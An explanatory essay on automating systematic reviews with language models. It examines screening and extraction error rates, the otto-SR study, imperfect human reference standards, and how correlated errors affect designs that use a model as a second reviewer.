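# Human verification of machine-produced evidence syntheses that no person fully reads

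## Systematic reviews and the steps a machine now performs

A systematic review collects, appraises and combines all the research on a question, using a method that its authors fix in advance. Many systematic reviews end in a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of several studies into one pooled estimate. Doctors, guideline panels and the agencies that decide which treatments a health service pays for rely on these reviews, largely because few of them have time to read the trials themselves.

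Language models, programs trained on large bodies of text that can follow written instructions about a document, have begun to take over parts of the reading. By 2026 several research groups had built systems that go from a question to a pooled estimate, so a medical evidence synthesis can now exist without anyone having read all of it. People can still check parts of it, but how much a check establishes depends on which part they look at. Following one review through its steps shows why.

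### One review, from question to pooled estimate

Suppose a team wants to know whether adults with migraine have attacks on fewer days per month if they take a certain daily tablet instead of a placebo. (The drug and its figures are invented.) The team first writes a protocol, which states the patients, comparisons, outcomes and trial designs the review will include.

The team then searches for studies. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces reviews of health care, requires reviewers to search several bibliographic databases and the registers where researchers list their trials (Cochrane, 2023). The team's queries return 14,700 records, each consisting of a title and usually an abstract. Because the databases overlap, software removes 4,400 duplicates, which leaves 10,300 records.

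Screening means deciding which of these records meet the eligibility criteria. The reviewers exclude 10,000 on title and abstract alone. They obtain the other 300 papers, read them in full and exclude 204 more, leaving 96 reports. Some trials have produced two or three papers each, so the team links reports by registration number, sponsor, sites and numbers of participants, as Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) advise in *Chapter 5* of Cochrane's handbook. The 96 reports describe 80 studies.

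These proportions are fairly close to real ones. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, 2026) started with 11,226 database records, removed 3,385 duplicates, screened the remaining 7,841 and took 342 to the full-text stage. However, it kept a larger share of the records it screened, 2.7% compared with under 1% in the migraine review.

Next the team extracts the number of patients, the average change in migraine days and the standard deviation, which measures how widely patients varied, for each group in each trial. Papers often omit the standard deviation, so the reviewer has to calculate it from a confidence interval or a P value. Suppose all 80 trials supply usable figures, although that would be unusual. The reviewers also judge each result's risk of bias, meaning how far the trial's design or conduct may have distorted it. For instance, they look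 at the randomisation and at how many patients dropped out.

The meta-analysis is a weighted average in which more precise trials count for more. The result is 1.4 fewer migraine days a month (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.8). Finally, the team rates its certainty in that figure as "moderate" using GRADE, a scheme that lowers the rating for risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness, imprecision and signs of unpublished results.

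### What people do twice, and how long it takes

Cochrane requires at least two people, working independently, to decide whether each study is eligible, extract the outcome data and judge risk of bias. Neither sees the other's answers until both have finished, and they settle disagreements by a procedure fixed beforehand. Cochrane says this reduces mistakes and limits the influence of one person's biases on what enters the review. Outcome data matter most because they directly affect the conclusions. Li and colleagues also observe that peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely detect extraction errors.

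Cochrane's rule is looser for titles and abstracts, where a second screener is desirable but not mandatory. JBI, another organisation that sets review methods, asks for two or more screeners at both this stage and the full-text stage in *4.2.6 Selection of studies*. In *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature*, Tóth, Berek and colleagues (2024) had single reviewers screen 5,321 records and used double review only for the 411 full texts. So even before language models, sometimes only one person looked at an excluded record, and only at its abstract.

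Systematic reviews take a long time to produce. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 analysis by Borah and colleagues of 195 reviews, which took 67.3 weeks on average from registration to publication and had five authors each. Cochrane's own reviews have taken longer, with a median of 2.4 years from protocol to publication, according to *Study-based registers reduce waste in systematic reviewing*. Reviewers also tend to underestimate the time they need. In *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review*, which covers reviews of animal studies, reviewers planned for a median of 6.8 months but needed 11.5 just to reach submission. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) puts the labour for a traditional review at about 1,100 person-hours.

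### Which steps language models perform

Software has helped with screening for well over a decade, mostly by ranking the records most likely to be relevant first, with a person still deciding on each. Generative tools can make the decision. *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*, in The New Republic, explains this difference well. Research has concentrated on the most tedious steps. Of the 222 studies that Harasgama included, 137 dealt with title and abstract screening and 58 with data extraction.

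AI tools now also perform later steps of a systematic review. Lin and Yeh compared six tools, including their own, meta-pipe, using documentation available in March 2026. All six used AI to screen titles and abstracts and to extract at least some data. Three used it on full texts, and two used it to judge risk of bias. Only meta-pipe offered help with GRADE, and a person had to confirm the rating. In meta-pipe, ordinary statistical software calculates the pooled estimate.

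*ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model screens records and extracts data. To screen a record, the model receives its title and abstract, the eligibility criteria and some written guidance. It returns a one-sentence reason and one of five labels, from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include". Only the two "exclude" labels remove a record, so uncertain ones go on to full-text review. For extraction, the model receives up to 400,000 characters of the paper and returns a value for each field, along with a verbatim excerpt and a page number.

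Other systems perform the whole review. AutoSynthesis (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) takes a question in plain language, writes the search, screens studies, extracts their data, converts the results to a common scale and pools them.

### Measuring a screener

Suppose that 100 of the migraine team's 10,300 records are truly eligible, though nobody on the team knows this. Every record then falls into one of four cells.

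| Screening decision | Truly eligible | Truly ineligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept for full-text reading | 96 | 204 | 300 |
| Excluded | 4 | 9,996 | 10,000 |
| Total | 100 | 10,200 | 10,300 |

Recall, which many papers call sensitivity, is the share of truly eligible records that the screener keeps, here 96 of 100, or 96%. Specificity is the share of ineligible records that the screener excludes, here 9,996 of 10,200, or 98%. Elusion is the share of excluded records that were eligible, here 4 of 10,000, or 0.04%. In a real evaluation, the "truly" columns come from a reference standard, a set of answers that the evaluators treat as correct. This standard is usually produced by people, who also make mistakes.

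Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is close to useless here because under 1% of records are eligible, so the score depends almost entirely on the ineligible ones. The screener in the table gets 10,092 of 10,300 decisions right, or 98.0%. A program that excluded every record without looking would get 10,200 right, or 99.0%, but would leave the team with no studies. Cruz and colleagues cite a real case, an evaluation by Khraisha and colleagues in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, matched human accuracy on some tasks until the evaluators allowed for chance agreement and for the imbalance between eligible and ineligible records.

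Elusion, the share of excluded records that were eligible, can mislead in much the same way. If the screener excludes 10,000 records, including 50 of the 100 that were eligible, elusion is only 0.5% even though the screener has missed half the eligible records. Low elusion is therefore reassuring only if one also knows roughly how many eligible records there were.

None of these figures covers the search. The table omits any trial that the queries never retrieved, so a review can lack a fifth of the relevant evidence even if its screener has perfect recall.

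### Validation, verification and audit

Papers on these tools use several words for checking interchangeably. Validation means measuring a tool's performance on cases with known answers. Xue and colleagues validated ReviewPilot's screening on 5,614 records that expert reviewers at Imperial College London had already sorted. The result describes the tool's performance on those records, and applying it to a new review requires justification. The experts had included 15.2% of the records, compared with under 1% in the migraine review. A screener with 96% recall and 98% specificity would be right about nine in ten of the records it kept in the first collection, but only about one in three in the second. The developers also acknowledge that they refined their screening procedure using scores on the same records, so those scores probably overstate its performance.

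Verification means checking the particular output that someone will use, such as a decision to exclude a study or an extracted standard deviation. A tool's "verified" label can mean less than that. ReviewPilot marks an extracted value "verified" when software finds the quoted excerpt in the paper's text. Xue and colleagues note that this establishes only that the words are there. If the model quoted the placebo group's result perfectly but entered it as the drug group's, the value would still be marked "verified".

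In an audit, a person verifies a sample and uses it to infer something about the rest. The sample must be random for this inference to be valid. Someone who checks the 200 exclusions to which the model assigned the lowest confidence may well find more errors than in a random sample of 200, but cannot use them to estimate how many errors are among the other 9,800.

### Four degrees of human reading

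The most thorough arrangement is for people to read all 10,300 records and all 300 papers, using the model, if at all, only as an extra reviewer.

People can instead check every machine answer. The number of items stays the same, but the task changes because the checker sees "exclude, no placebo group" before forming a view of the abstract. People tend to accept an answer that is already on the screen, which is known as automation bias. Some checkers will read the model's reason and skip the abstract, which saves time but reduces scrutiny.

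It takes less work to have people check only the records on which two machine passes disagree. If the passes differ on 2% of the records, a person reads 206 and nobody reads the other 10,094. How much the agreement shows depends on where the two answers came from. Lin and Yeh have one model screen every record twice, which they say measures the stability of its decisions and is not independent assessment. If the model misunderstands a criterion the same way both times, it produces no disagreement to check. Tools that choose which items a person sees have much the same weakness. For example, meta-pipe flags doubtful extractions using confidence scores that its authors call uncalibrated, so it does not flag a mistake that received a high score.

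People can instead check only a sample, perhaps a few hundred of the 10,000 excluded records and a handful of the 80 studies. Although this requires the least reading, a random sample can catch a mistake the machine made with high confidence, which checking disagreements may never catch.

Real projects mix these arrangements from step to step. Cruz and colleagues compared 16 systems, in which the human role ranges from two independent reviewers through "reviewer verifies" to "minimal". A checkpoint in the design does not guarantee that a person decided anything. Cruz and colleagues' own system, PARIS, stops three times for a researcher's decision, but when they audited two of its runs, they found that some of these decisions had been delegated or were missing from the record.

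### Where errors enter, and which ones come to light

Some mistakes have a good chance of surfacing later in the review, and others have almost none.

| Step | An error that can enter | Could a later step reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The query lacks a synonym and misses a trial | Sometimes, through reference lists, earlier reviews or a repeat search |
| Removal of duplicates | Software deletes a distinct trial that resembles another | Rarely, and by the same routes |
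| Title and abstract screening | The screener excludes an eligible trial | Rarely, since nobody opens the paper again |
| Full-text screening | The screener admits a trial that measured something else | Often, because extraction goes back to the same paper |
| Linking of reports | One trial counts as two | Sometimes, when extraction turns up identical numbers |
| Data extraction | The extractor swaps two groups or reads the wrong table | Sometimes, if someone compares each effect with the original report |
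| Risk-of-bias judgement | A trial with heavy dropout gets a "low risk" rating | Rarely, unless someone rereads the evidence for the rating |
| Meta-analysis | The analyst reverses the direction of a scale | Usually, if others can rerun the calculation |
| Rating of certainty | The team overlooks inconsistency between trials | Only if a reader goes back through the reasons for the rating |

Several of these later checks are standard practice. Cochrane requires reviewers to search the reference lists of included studies, to rerun old searches before publication, and to compare the size and direction of each effect with what the trial itself reported. That comparison catches a reversed sign but is much less likely to catch a wrong number that looks plausible.

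Title and abstract screening has the least protection against unnoticed errors. Cochrane asks reviewers to explain each exclusion that a reader might question, but requires only a count of records excluded on title and abstract. In the published migraine review, the four lost records would be counted in the figure "10,000 excluded" but not identified.

How far such losses compound is unclear. If errors were independent, ten stages that are each 95% reliable would together be about 60% reliable. Lin and Yeh, who make this calculation, think it substantially overstates the problem, partly because people correct some errors along the way. They report no validation data, so their pipeline's actual reliability is unknown.

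Taherinezhad and colleagues tested AutoSynthesis on one question that a human team had already answered, whether messages written by language models persuade people better than other messages do. The system recovered five of the human team's seven studies. Its search missed one of the other two, and it could not obtain the PDF of the second. It also included a study of which messages people preferred, which the lead author of the human review judged not directly relevant. Its pooled effect was 0.143 standard deviations, against 0.020 in the human review. Taherinezhad and colleagues regard these results as broadly similar because the gap falls within a tolerance of 0.20 used in earlier work on reanalysis. That judgment seems generous, since the system's own 95% interval of 0.059 to 0.226 excludes the human figure, and a reader would infer a small advantage for language models from one result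 and almost none from the other.

Taherinezhad and colleagues could trace these discrepancies because they had a finished human review to compare with the machine's. A team that asks a new question has no such review. Suppose the migraine review comes with a note that a model did the screening and extraction, and that a person checked 400 of the 10,000 exclusions and 8 of the 80 studies and found no errors. What can a reader conclude about the other 9,600 exclusions, the other 72 studies and the 1.4 days?

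## What counts as a correct answer when human reviewers also err

Readers of the migraine review could ask how its model performed on earlier reviews, where people had done the same work. If it did as well as those people, there would be a case for trusting the new review about as much as a conventional one. That case depends on how well people do the work and on the reference standard, which people usually produced too.

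### How often people err

The clearest evidence on screening comes from a randomised trial reported in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020). The researchers recruited 280 volunteers through the online platform Cochrane Crowd and gave each 100 abstracts on either a drug topic or a public health topic. They scored the volunteers' 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts against two published reviews. Single screeners missed 13% of the relevant studies (recall 86.6%, 95% confidence interval 80.6% to 91.2%), while pairs missed 3% (recall 97.5%, interval 95.1% to 98.8%). Pairs also let more irrelevant abstracts through (specificity 68.7%, compared with 79.2% for single screeners), as one would expect if a record stays in whenever either screener includes it.

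Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, studied 25 reviews from one American centre, in which pairs of reviewers had screened 139,467 records. They counted a reviewer's decision on an abstract as an error if it did not match the review's final list of studies. By that measure, 10.76% of decisions were wrong, and the average error rate ranged from about 6% in haematology to 21% in primary care.

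Wrong exclusions account for at most about 2.7 percentage points of the 10.76% error rate. Only 5.48% of the records ended up in the reviews, and at least one of the two screeners must have kept each of those, so at most half of the screening decisions on them were wrong. The other errors were records that a screener kept and the team later rejected on full text, although keeping a record is often right when its abstract is unclear. The most damaging error is when both screeners wrongly exclude a study, and as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the method cannot detect it.

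The figures for data extraction look much worse. In *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), a crossover trial, 100 postgraduate students extracted data from 10 trials of drugs and 10 trials of other treatments. The error rate, counted by trial, was 64.65% for the drug trials and 59.90% for the others. Double-checking reduced these rates to 44.88% and 39.54%. Experienced reviewers may well do better than students. Counting by trial also makes the rates high, presumably because a single wrong number is enough for the whole trial to count as wrong. If each trial supplies four numbers and a person has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, about 59% of the trials will contain at least one mistake.

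### Scoring a machine against an imperfect reference

Suppose 100 studies are eligible for a review, and the reference is the list of 85 that an earlier human team found. A machine finds 95, of which 82 are on the team's list.

| | In the reference | Missing from the reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the machine | 82 | 13 | 95 |
| Missed by the machine | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

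The evaluators count only the studies in the first column as eligible, so they calculate the machine's recall as 82 of 85, or 96.5%, when the true figure is 95 of 100, or 95%. They also count the 13 eligible studies in the second column as false positives, which penalizes the machine for correctly including studies that the team missed. Nobody sees the two studies that both the machine and the team missed.

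Rechecking the disagreements is an obvious remedy, but it can make the recall estimate less accurate. If two people reread the 16 studies on which the machine and the reference differ, and judge every one correctly, the 13 finds count in the machine's favour and the reference grows to 98 studies. The machine's recall on the new reference is then 95 of 98, or 96.9%. This is further from its true recall than the first estimate was, because the reference still lacks the two studies that everyone missed.

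In this example the distortion is small because the machine finds most of the studies the team overlooked. A second machine might find 83 of the team's 85 studies and none of the other 15. It would score 97.6% against the team's list, better than the first machine, although its true recall is 83%. So a high score against a human reference can come from either excellent screening or closely reproducing the reference team's mistakes.

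### The otto-SR study

The most ambitious claim that a machine outperforms human reviewers concerns otto-SR, a system built by Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues. They describe it in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a preprint first posted in June 2025 and since revised. According to the otto-SR web page *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first converts the PDFs to text, then OpenAI's GPT-4.1 screens abstracts and full texts, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high extracts the data.

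The revised study has four phases. In the first two, graduate-level researchers did the same tasks as the machine.

| Phase | Material | Reference standard | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | The original reviews' decisions after full-text reading | Recall 96.7%, specificity 97.9% | Recall 81.7%, specificity 98.1% |
| Data extraction | 4,495 data points from 495 studies in 7 reviews | The original reviews' data, after blinded adjudication | 93.1% accurate | 79.7% accurate |
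| Risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | The original judgements, after blinded adjudication | Agreement of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.74 on three standard tools, where 1 is perfect | No human comparison |
| Reproducing and updating reviews | 146,276 records from 12 Cochrane reviews | The original reviews, with two people examining discrepancies | 114 eligible studies | 64 eligible studies |

These results are strong, and the gap in screening recall is too large to dismiss. Still, the human recall of 81.7% is low compared with the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, where even single screeners reached 86.6%. Strictness may explain part of the difference, since reviewers who reject more records usually miss more eligible ones. The researchers who competed with otto-SR rejected 98.1% of the ineligible records, whereas the pairs in the earlier trial rejected only 68.7%. The tasks also differed,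 because the otto-SR test used the decision after full-text reading as its reference.

On extraction, otto-SR made about a third as many errors as the human reviewers. Its accuracy was 93.1%, but each trial in the migraine review supplies six numbers, three for each group. If errors were independent, about 28 of the 80 trials would contain at least one wrong number at otto-SR's error rate, and about 60 would at the human rate. Both figures are probably too high because real errors tend to cluster in badly reported papers, but a checker would still have many errors to find in otto-SR's work.

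The fourth phase turned up nearly twice as many eligible studies as the original Cochrane authors had found. In the first version of the preprint, Cao and colleagues wrote that the original authors had "likely missed" the additional studies, a median of two per review. Half the reviews therefore gained two at most, and most of the additional studies must have come from the other half. Some may also be newer than the original searches, because the team set out to update the reviews as well as reproduce them.

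If the Cochrane authors really did miss that many, the reference list in the first phase is probably incomplete too. It came from the original reviews' own decisions, and it is hard to see why those five reviews would be much more complete than twelve from Cochrane. Some of otto-SR's apparent false positives in screening were then probably correct, like the 13 in the example above, and its recall was measured against an incomplete list.

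Cao and colleagues report that two people reviewed every discrepancy between the machine and the original review. This is a real safeguard, since both had to agree that a study was eligible before it could count as a new find. But it doesn't catch errors that the machine and the original review shared. If both had excluded an eligible study, or taken the same wrong number from a table, there was no discrepancy to review. The safeguard also doesn't cover the search. The first version describes a workflow running from initial search to analysis, but the first step on the web page is for a user to upload the citations.

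The two versions of the abstract give the same figures for screening and extraction but make different claims. In June 2025 Cao and colleagues wrote that otto-SR outperformed "traditional dual human workflows" and had redone about 12 work-years of reviewing in two days. They concluded that language models can conduct reviews "autonomously" and with "superhuman performance". In the revised abstract they removed these claims, added the risk-of-bias phase, and explained that two people verified the screening and extraction outputs used in the meta-analyses, a step missing from the first abstract. The pooled results of the fourth phase, which made two effects newly significant and another no longer significant, were therefore based on machine output that people had checked. Cao used "superhuman performance" again in an abstract for a health economics conference in May 2026.

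Outsiders have had little chance to test these claims. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and as of 2026 the tool's developers had not released it publicly, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians. The page's compiler had spoken to the developers but wrote in July 2025 that assessing the tool was impossible without access to it.

### Less favourable results

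Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025) were much more pessimistic in *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*. They searched in January 2025 for peer-reviewed studies that compared generative AI with people on a review task, and found 19. The tools did worst at searching, missing 68% to 96% (median 91%) of the relevant studies that people had found. Extraction errors ranged from 4% to 31% (median 14%) and risk-of-bias errors from 10% to 56% (median 27%). Clark and colleagues concluded that nobody should use these tools for searching, and that the other tasks need human oversight.

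In the screening results table by Clark and colleagues, the models wrongly excluded between 0% and 29% of relevant records, with a median of 10%, and wrongly kept between 1% and 83% of irrelevant ones, with a median of 28%. Their abstract reports these two medians the wrong way round. By the table's correct figures, the typical model lost about as many relevant studies as a single human screener in the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, and its main fault was keeping too many irrelevant ones.

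In one of the 19 studies, by Issaiy and colleagues, ChatGPT made errors on 31% of the records and a group of non-experts on only 6%. Yet ChatGPT missed 8 of the 148 relevant records, while the non-experts missed 56. Nearly all of ChatGPT's extra errors were including irrelevant records. Someone would have to read and discard these, which takes time but doesn't remove evidence from the review.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) is a more recent comparison that used newer models on a harder task. The review mapped research on how gaze conveys meaning between people. A paper can rely on eye tracking throughout without being about that, so screeners had to interpret each abstract to judge what the study was about. The review lead first discarded 4,160 records on their titles alone. The remaining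 1,131 then went through nine separate screenings. The lead did one, four trained students shared another, and versions of ChatGPT and Gemini did the other seven in March 2026.

To build a reference, the team sought the full text of every record that the lead, the students or either of two chosen model runs had kept. The lead read the 859 available papers and judged 316 eligible. Against those 316, recall was 82.9% for the lead's own screening, 82.3% for the students' and between 66.1% and 83.9% for the seven model runs. The model run with the highest recall kept 57% of all records for full-text reading, while the lead kept 42%.

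GPT-5.4's recall depended on how the team supplied the records. It recovered 82.6% of the eligible studies when it received files of about 100 records, and 66.8% when it received all 1,131 at once. Repeating the first procedure a day later gave almost the same recall, 82.9%. But the two runs classified 94 records differently, and 29 of these were eligible studies that only one run had kept. A published recall figure can thus stay nearly the same across runs that keep different studies.

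This reference has gaps too. The team never retrieved 209 records that all four chosen screenings had rejected. One later model run marked 13 of them to keep, and when the researchers reread those abstracts, they could not confidently exclude two.

### Why the results differ so much

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks. A screener works from an abstract and a list of criteria, whereas a searcher has to anticipate the words that authors and indexers used in papers it has not seen. otto-SR's good performance at screening is therefore consistent with Clark and colleagues' review, in which the tools performed very poorly at searching. Error rates for risk-of-bias assessment in that review also differed by study type. They were 10% to 15% for randomised trials and 40% to 56% for observational studies.

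Results also depend on which model the evaluators used. Clark and colleagues collected studies of systems from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, all older than the models in otto-SR. In one study, Claude 2 made 6 errors on 160 data points from ten papers, while ChatGPT made 49 on the same points. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models on the same five reviews. Two had a recall of at least 90% on titles and abstracts in every review, and the third never reached 90%. Newer models do not always do better, however. GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-4.1, but its recall in the gaze review was well below otto-SR's, probably because the question was harder and the reference stricter.

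The choice of reference may be the least appreciated of these differences. In most rows of Clark and colleagues' table, the human error rate is 0% because the human decisions were the reference. Figalová and colleagues instead pooled several screenings, so each could lose marks for missing studies that another had found. If their reference had been only the eligible studies that the lead kept, the lead would have scored 100% and GPT-5.4 would still have scored about 82%. Readers would then have seen a large human advantage, although the data show almost none.

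### Whether a machine that beats people still needs a check

Results like those for otto-SR invite an argument that human checking has become unnecessary. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The machine makes fewer errors than human reviewers.
2. It will also make fewer errors on the next review.
3. Readers already accept the work of human reviewers without checking it.
4. Anyone who accepts one reviewer's work unchecked should also accept the unchecked work of a more accurate reviewer.
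5. Therefore nobody needs to check the machine's review.

The first premise is plausible for some tasks. otto-SR outperformed the human reviewers it was compared with at screening and extraction. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, a 2025 test on material from 23 Cochrane reviews, reports a best human recall of 77.5% and a best model recall of 100%. But the premise is false for searching, judging by the evidence that Clark and colleagues collected. Whether it holds also depends on which human reviewers are used for comparison. Pairs recovered 97.5% of relevant studies in the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues. In the gaze review, the lead and the students together recovered 98.1%, more than any reported model run or pair of model runs. Both figures are higher than otto-SR's 96.7%, though they come from different material and the pairs kept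 far more irrelevant records.

The second premise holds only if a tool's average performance predicts its performance on a single review. In that 2025 test, the researchers chose the best combinations of model and prompt on a set of 800 records, then applied them to 119,695 records from full searches. Recall then ranged from 75.6% to 100%. A team with a new question doesn't know where in such a range its own review will fall, and the gaze review suggests that a detail like file size may matter as much as the choice of model. A tool's record on other reviews therefore cannot replace evidence about the current one. Wang and colleagues found that human performance also varies by topic, so this problem is not unique to machines.

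The third premise is true of most readers, but only because the second reviewer that Cochrane requires has already done the checking. Holding machines to the same standard as human reviewers would therefore mean having a second reviewer check their work too.

I think the argument fails mainly at the fourth premise, although it sounds like common sense. The value of a check depends on what it would catch, and a weaker reviewer can catch errors that a stronger one makes. In the worked example, the human team found only 85 of the 100 studies and the machine found 95, but the team's 85 included three of the five that the machine missed, so together they found 98. The premise also covers only the number of errors. A person who misunderstands how trials report standard errors will spoil one review, or a few, while a model with the same misunderstanding may repeat it in every review that relies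 on the model. Two errors of equal size also need not do equal damage to a conclusion.

Checking takes time and effort, and a tired person reviewing a very accurate machine's answers might add little, or even replace right answers with wrong ones. That is a reason to measure what particular checks achieve. The machine's higher score doesn't show that they achieve nothing, and the otto-SR study can't determine whether checking helps, because two people verified the outputs before the team pooled them.

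Wang and colleagues drew a more modest conclusion from human error rates, and it seems right. They argued that a screening tool should not be held to perfection and that errors at about the human rate may be acceptable. They suggested that a tool with about that error rate could serve as one of two reviewers, alongside a person.

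## Replacing the second human reviewer with a language model

Wang and colleagues' suggestion that a tool could serve as one of two reviewers is attractive because a person still reads every item, but the review needs only one human reader per item instead of two. Some teams already work this way. *Clustering-Based Outcome Models for Clinical Studies* (2026) is a scoping review, which maps the research in a field. The team split the full texts among eight people, with one person reading each paper. They also uploaded the papers to Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model, with the same criteria and extraction form. People then discussed only the papers on which a reviewer and Elicit disagreed.

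This arrangement exposes a reviewer's mistake only if Elicit does not make the same one. How much the team loses by replacing its second human reviewer therefore depends on how independent Elicit's mistakes are of the first reviewer's.

### Two kinds of independence

Reviewers are procedurally independent if neither sees the other's answer before giving their own. This is easy to arrange with a model, and it matters because people who see the machine's answer first tend to go along with it. They are also statistically independent only if their errors are uncorrelated, meaning that one reviewer is no more or less likely to miss a study when the other has missed it. Blinding does not guarantee this, because both reviewers still read the same abstract.

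Suppose that 90 of the 100 eligible studies in the migraine review have clear abstracts and 10 have vague ones that never mention a placebo. A person misses 8 of the clear studies and 5 of the vague ones, 13 in all. A model misses 1 clear study and 4 vague ones, 5 in all. Neither sees the other's answers, and within each group their misses are unrelated. If their errors were independent overall, the person would also miss 13% of the model's 5 missed studies, or 0.65 of a study on average. Instead, they both miss about two on average, nearly always vague ones, because the abstracts that are hard for the person are also hard for the model.

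The general formula for the probability that both reviewers miss a study is

m1 × m2 + r × √[m1(1 − m1) × m2(1 − m2)]

where m1 and m2 are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the extra overlap from correlation. With a person who misses 13% and a model that misses 5%, the pair loses 0.65% of eligible studies if r is 0 and about 2.8% if r is 0.3. In the example with vague abstracts, r is about 0.2. It cannot go above 0.59 at these miss rates, because at that point the person misses every study that the model misses and adds nothing to its recall.

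Two people's errors are not perfectly independent either. In the randomised trial with 280 volunteers, single screeners missed 13.4% of relevant studies and pairs missed 2.5%, which implies a correlation (r) of about 0.06. The confidence interval for the pairs is consistent with an r anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.27. A person who misses 13% of relevant studies and a model that misses 5% would together miss no more than the human pairs did, as long as r stayed below about 0.25. So if a model is more accurate than the person it replaces, its errors can be somewhat more correlated with the remaining reviewer's without the pair missing more studies.

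### What people read in each workflow

There are several ways to combine the two sets of answers. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* distinguishes using a model "in parallel" with a person, where a record stays in if either includes it, from using it "in series", where both must include it. In series, the migraine team would lose every study that either reviewer missed, which would be about 17% of the relevant studies if the errors were independent. In parallel, it would lose only the studies that both missed. The team would then have more papers to read in full, but it could discard the wrong inclusions at that stage.

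Teams can also send disagreements to another person. This leaves fewer full texts to read, although the adjudicator may reject an eligible study that one of the reviewers had kept. Data extraction needs some such procedure because a team cannot keep two different standard deviations for the same group. The adjudicator sees only disagreements, so an error can stay hidden if the person and the model both make it, whether they wrongly include a trial, wrongly exclude one, or enter the same wrong number.

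A more cautious design keeps both human reviewers, adds the model as a third, and has a senior reviewer settle any disagreements. In the design that requires the least human work, two models read everything and a person reviews only their disagreements.

The table assumes that a model misses 5% of eligible studies, one person misses 13%, two people together miss 2.5%, and adjudicators are always right. In the third row, r is the correlation between the model's misses and those of the human pair.

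| Workflow | What people read | Errors that stay hidden | Studies lost if r = 0 | Studies lost if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and model, keeping what either includes | Every abstract once | Studies that both exclude | 0.65% | 2.8% |
| Person and model, with another person settling conflicts | Every abstract once, conflicts again | Any error that both make | 0.65% | 2.8% |
| Two people and a model as third reviewer | Every abstract twice, conflicts again | Any error that all three make | 0.1% | 1.1% |
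| Two models, with a person settling conflicts | Conflicts only | Any error that both models make | 0.25% | 1.7% |

In the first three workflows, a person has read and misjudged every record that ends up wrongly classified, but in the last, no person has seen the records that both models got wrong.

Two models may well have more in common with each other than either has with a person, but the last column, which seems to favour two models over a person and a model, uses the same r for every row. If r were 0.6 for two models and 0.2 for a person and a model, the two models would lose 3.1% of the studies and the person and model would lose 2.1%. The person would then be the better partner for the model, despite missing more than twice as many studies as a second model would.

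### Trials of models as second and third reviewers

Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, tested Elicit and ChatGPT on 30 articles from three reviews that people had already completed. Each tool extracted the population, the study design and one outcome specific to the review from every article. Elicit's answer was complete and correct for 80 of these 90 items, and ChatGPT's for 76. The researchers propose that a tool replace the second extractor and that the second person instead reconcile the tool's answers with the first person's.

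The design is sensible, but the test does not show how often a tool repeats the mistakes of a person working alone, which is the most important thing to know about it. The researchers scored the tools against data on which two human extractors had already agreed. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* has a similar gap. It reports 92.4% agreement with human reviewers and a 5.2% error rate, which suggest that the model is competent, but not that it would catch the first reviewer's mistakes.

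In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues at McMaster University (2026) had two people and GPT-5 screen 251 full texts on three orthopaedic topics. A senior researcher settled every conflict. GPT-5 kept 37 of the 39 studies finally judged eligible, and it matched the senior researcher's decision in all seven cases where the two people had disagreed.

The cases where GPT-5 disagreed with both human reviewers are more informative. The adjudicator sided with the model in four of these seven cases. GPT-5 had rejected three papers that both people wrongly included and found one that both had missed. That is a useful contribution for under $6 in total, although the team still paid for two human readings of every paper.

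The adjudicator did not look at the other 237 papers. Where both people and GPT-5 agreed, Vivekanantha and colleagues assumed that the decision was correct, so any error that all three made counts as a success. GPT-5 had also selected the 251 papers by screening 4,353 titles and abstracts, so a study that it wrongly excluded at that stage could not count against it at the full-text stage.

*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* has the largest set of results on combinations of models, from its test on Cochrane reviews, though the models are now several generations old. In the small development set, 66 combinations, some of which included people, kept every eligible record. The highest precision among them was 46%, meaning that 46% of the records kept were eligible. On the full search results, the best precision fell to about 15%, so people would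 need to read roughly seven records for each eligible one. The combinations still reduced the screening workload by between 38% and 99%. Perfect recall on the development set is limited evidence, because with enough combinations a few are likely to do well there by luck.

Review teams have begun to use pairs of models on new questions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, two of Meta's Llama models screened the records, and people resolved disagreements and uncertain cases. On a sample that people had labelled, the models' recall was 67.5% and 80%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 6.5% of eligible studies. If the correlation between their errors (r) were 0.6, both would miss nearly 18%, only slightly less than the 20% that the better model missed alone. The reviewers rightly did not let either model exclude records by itself,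 but this safeguard still depends heavily on how often both models confidently made the same mistake.

### How often reviewers make the same errors

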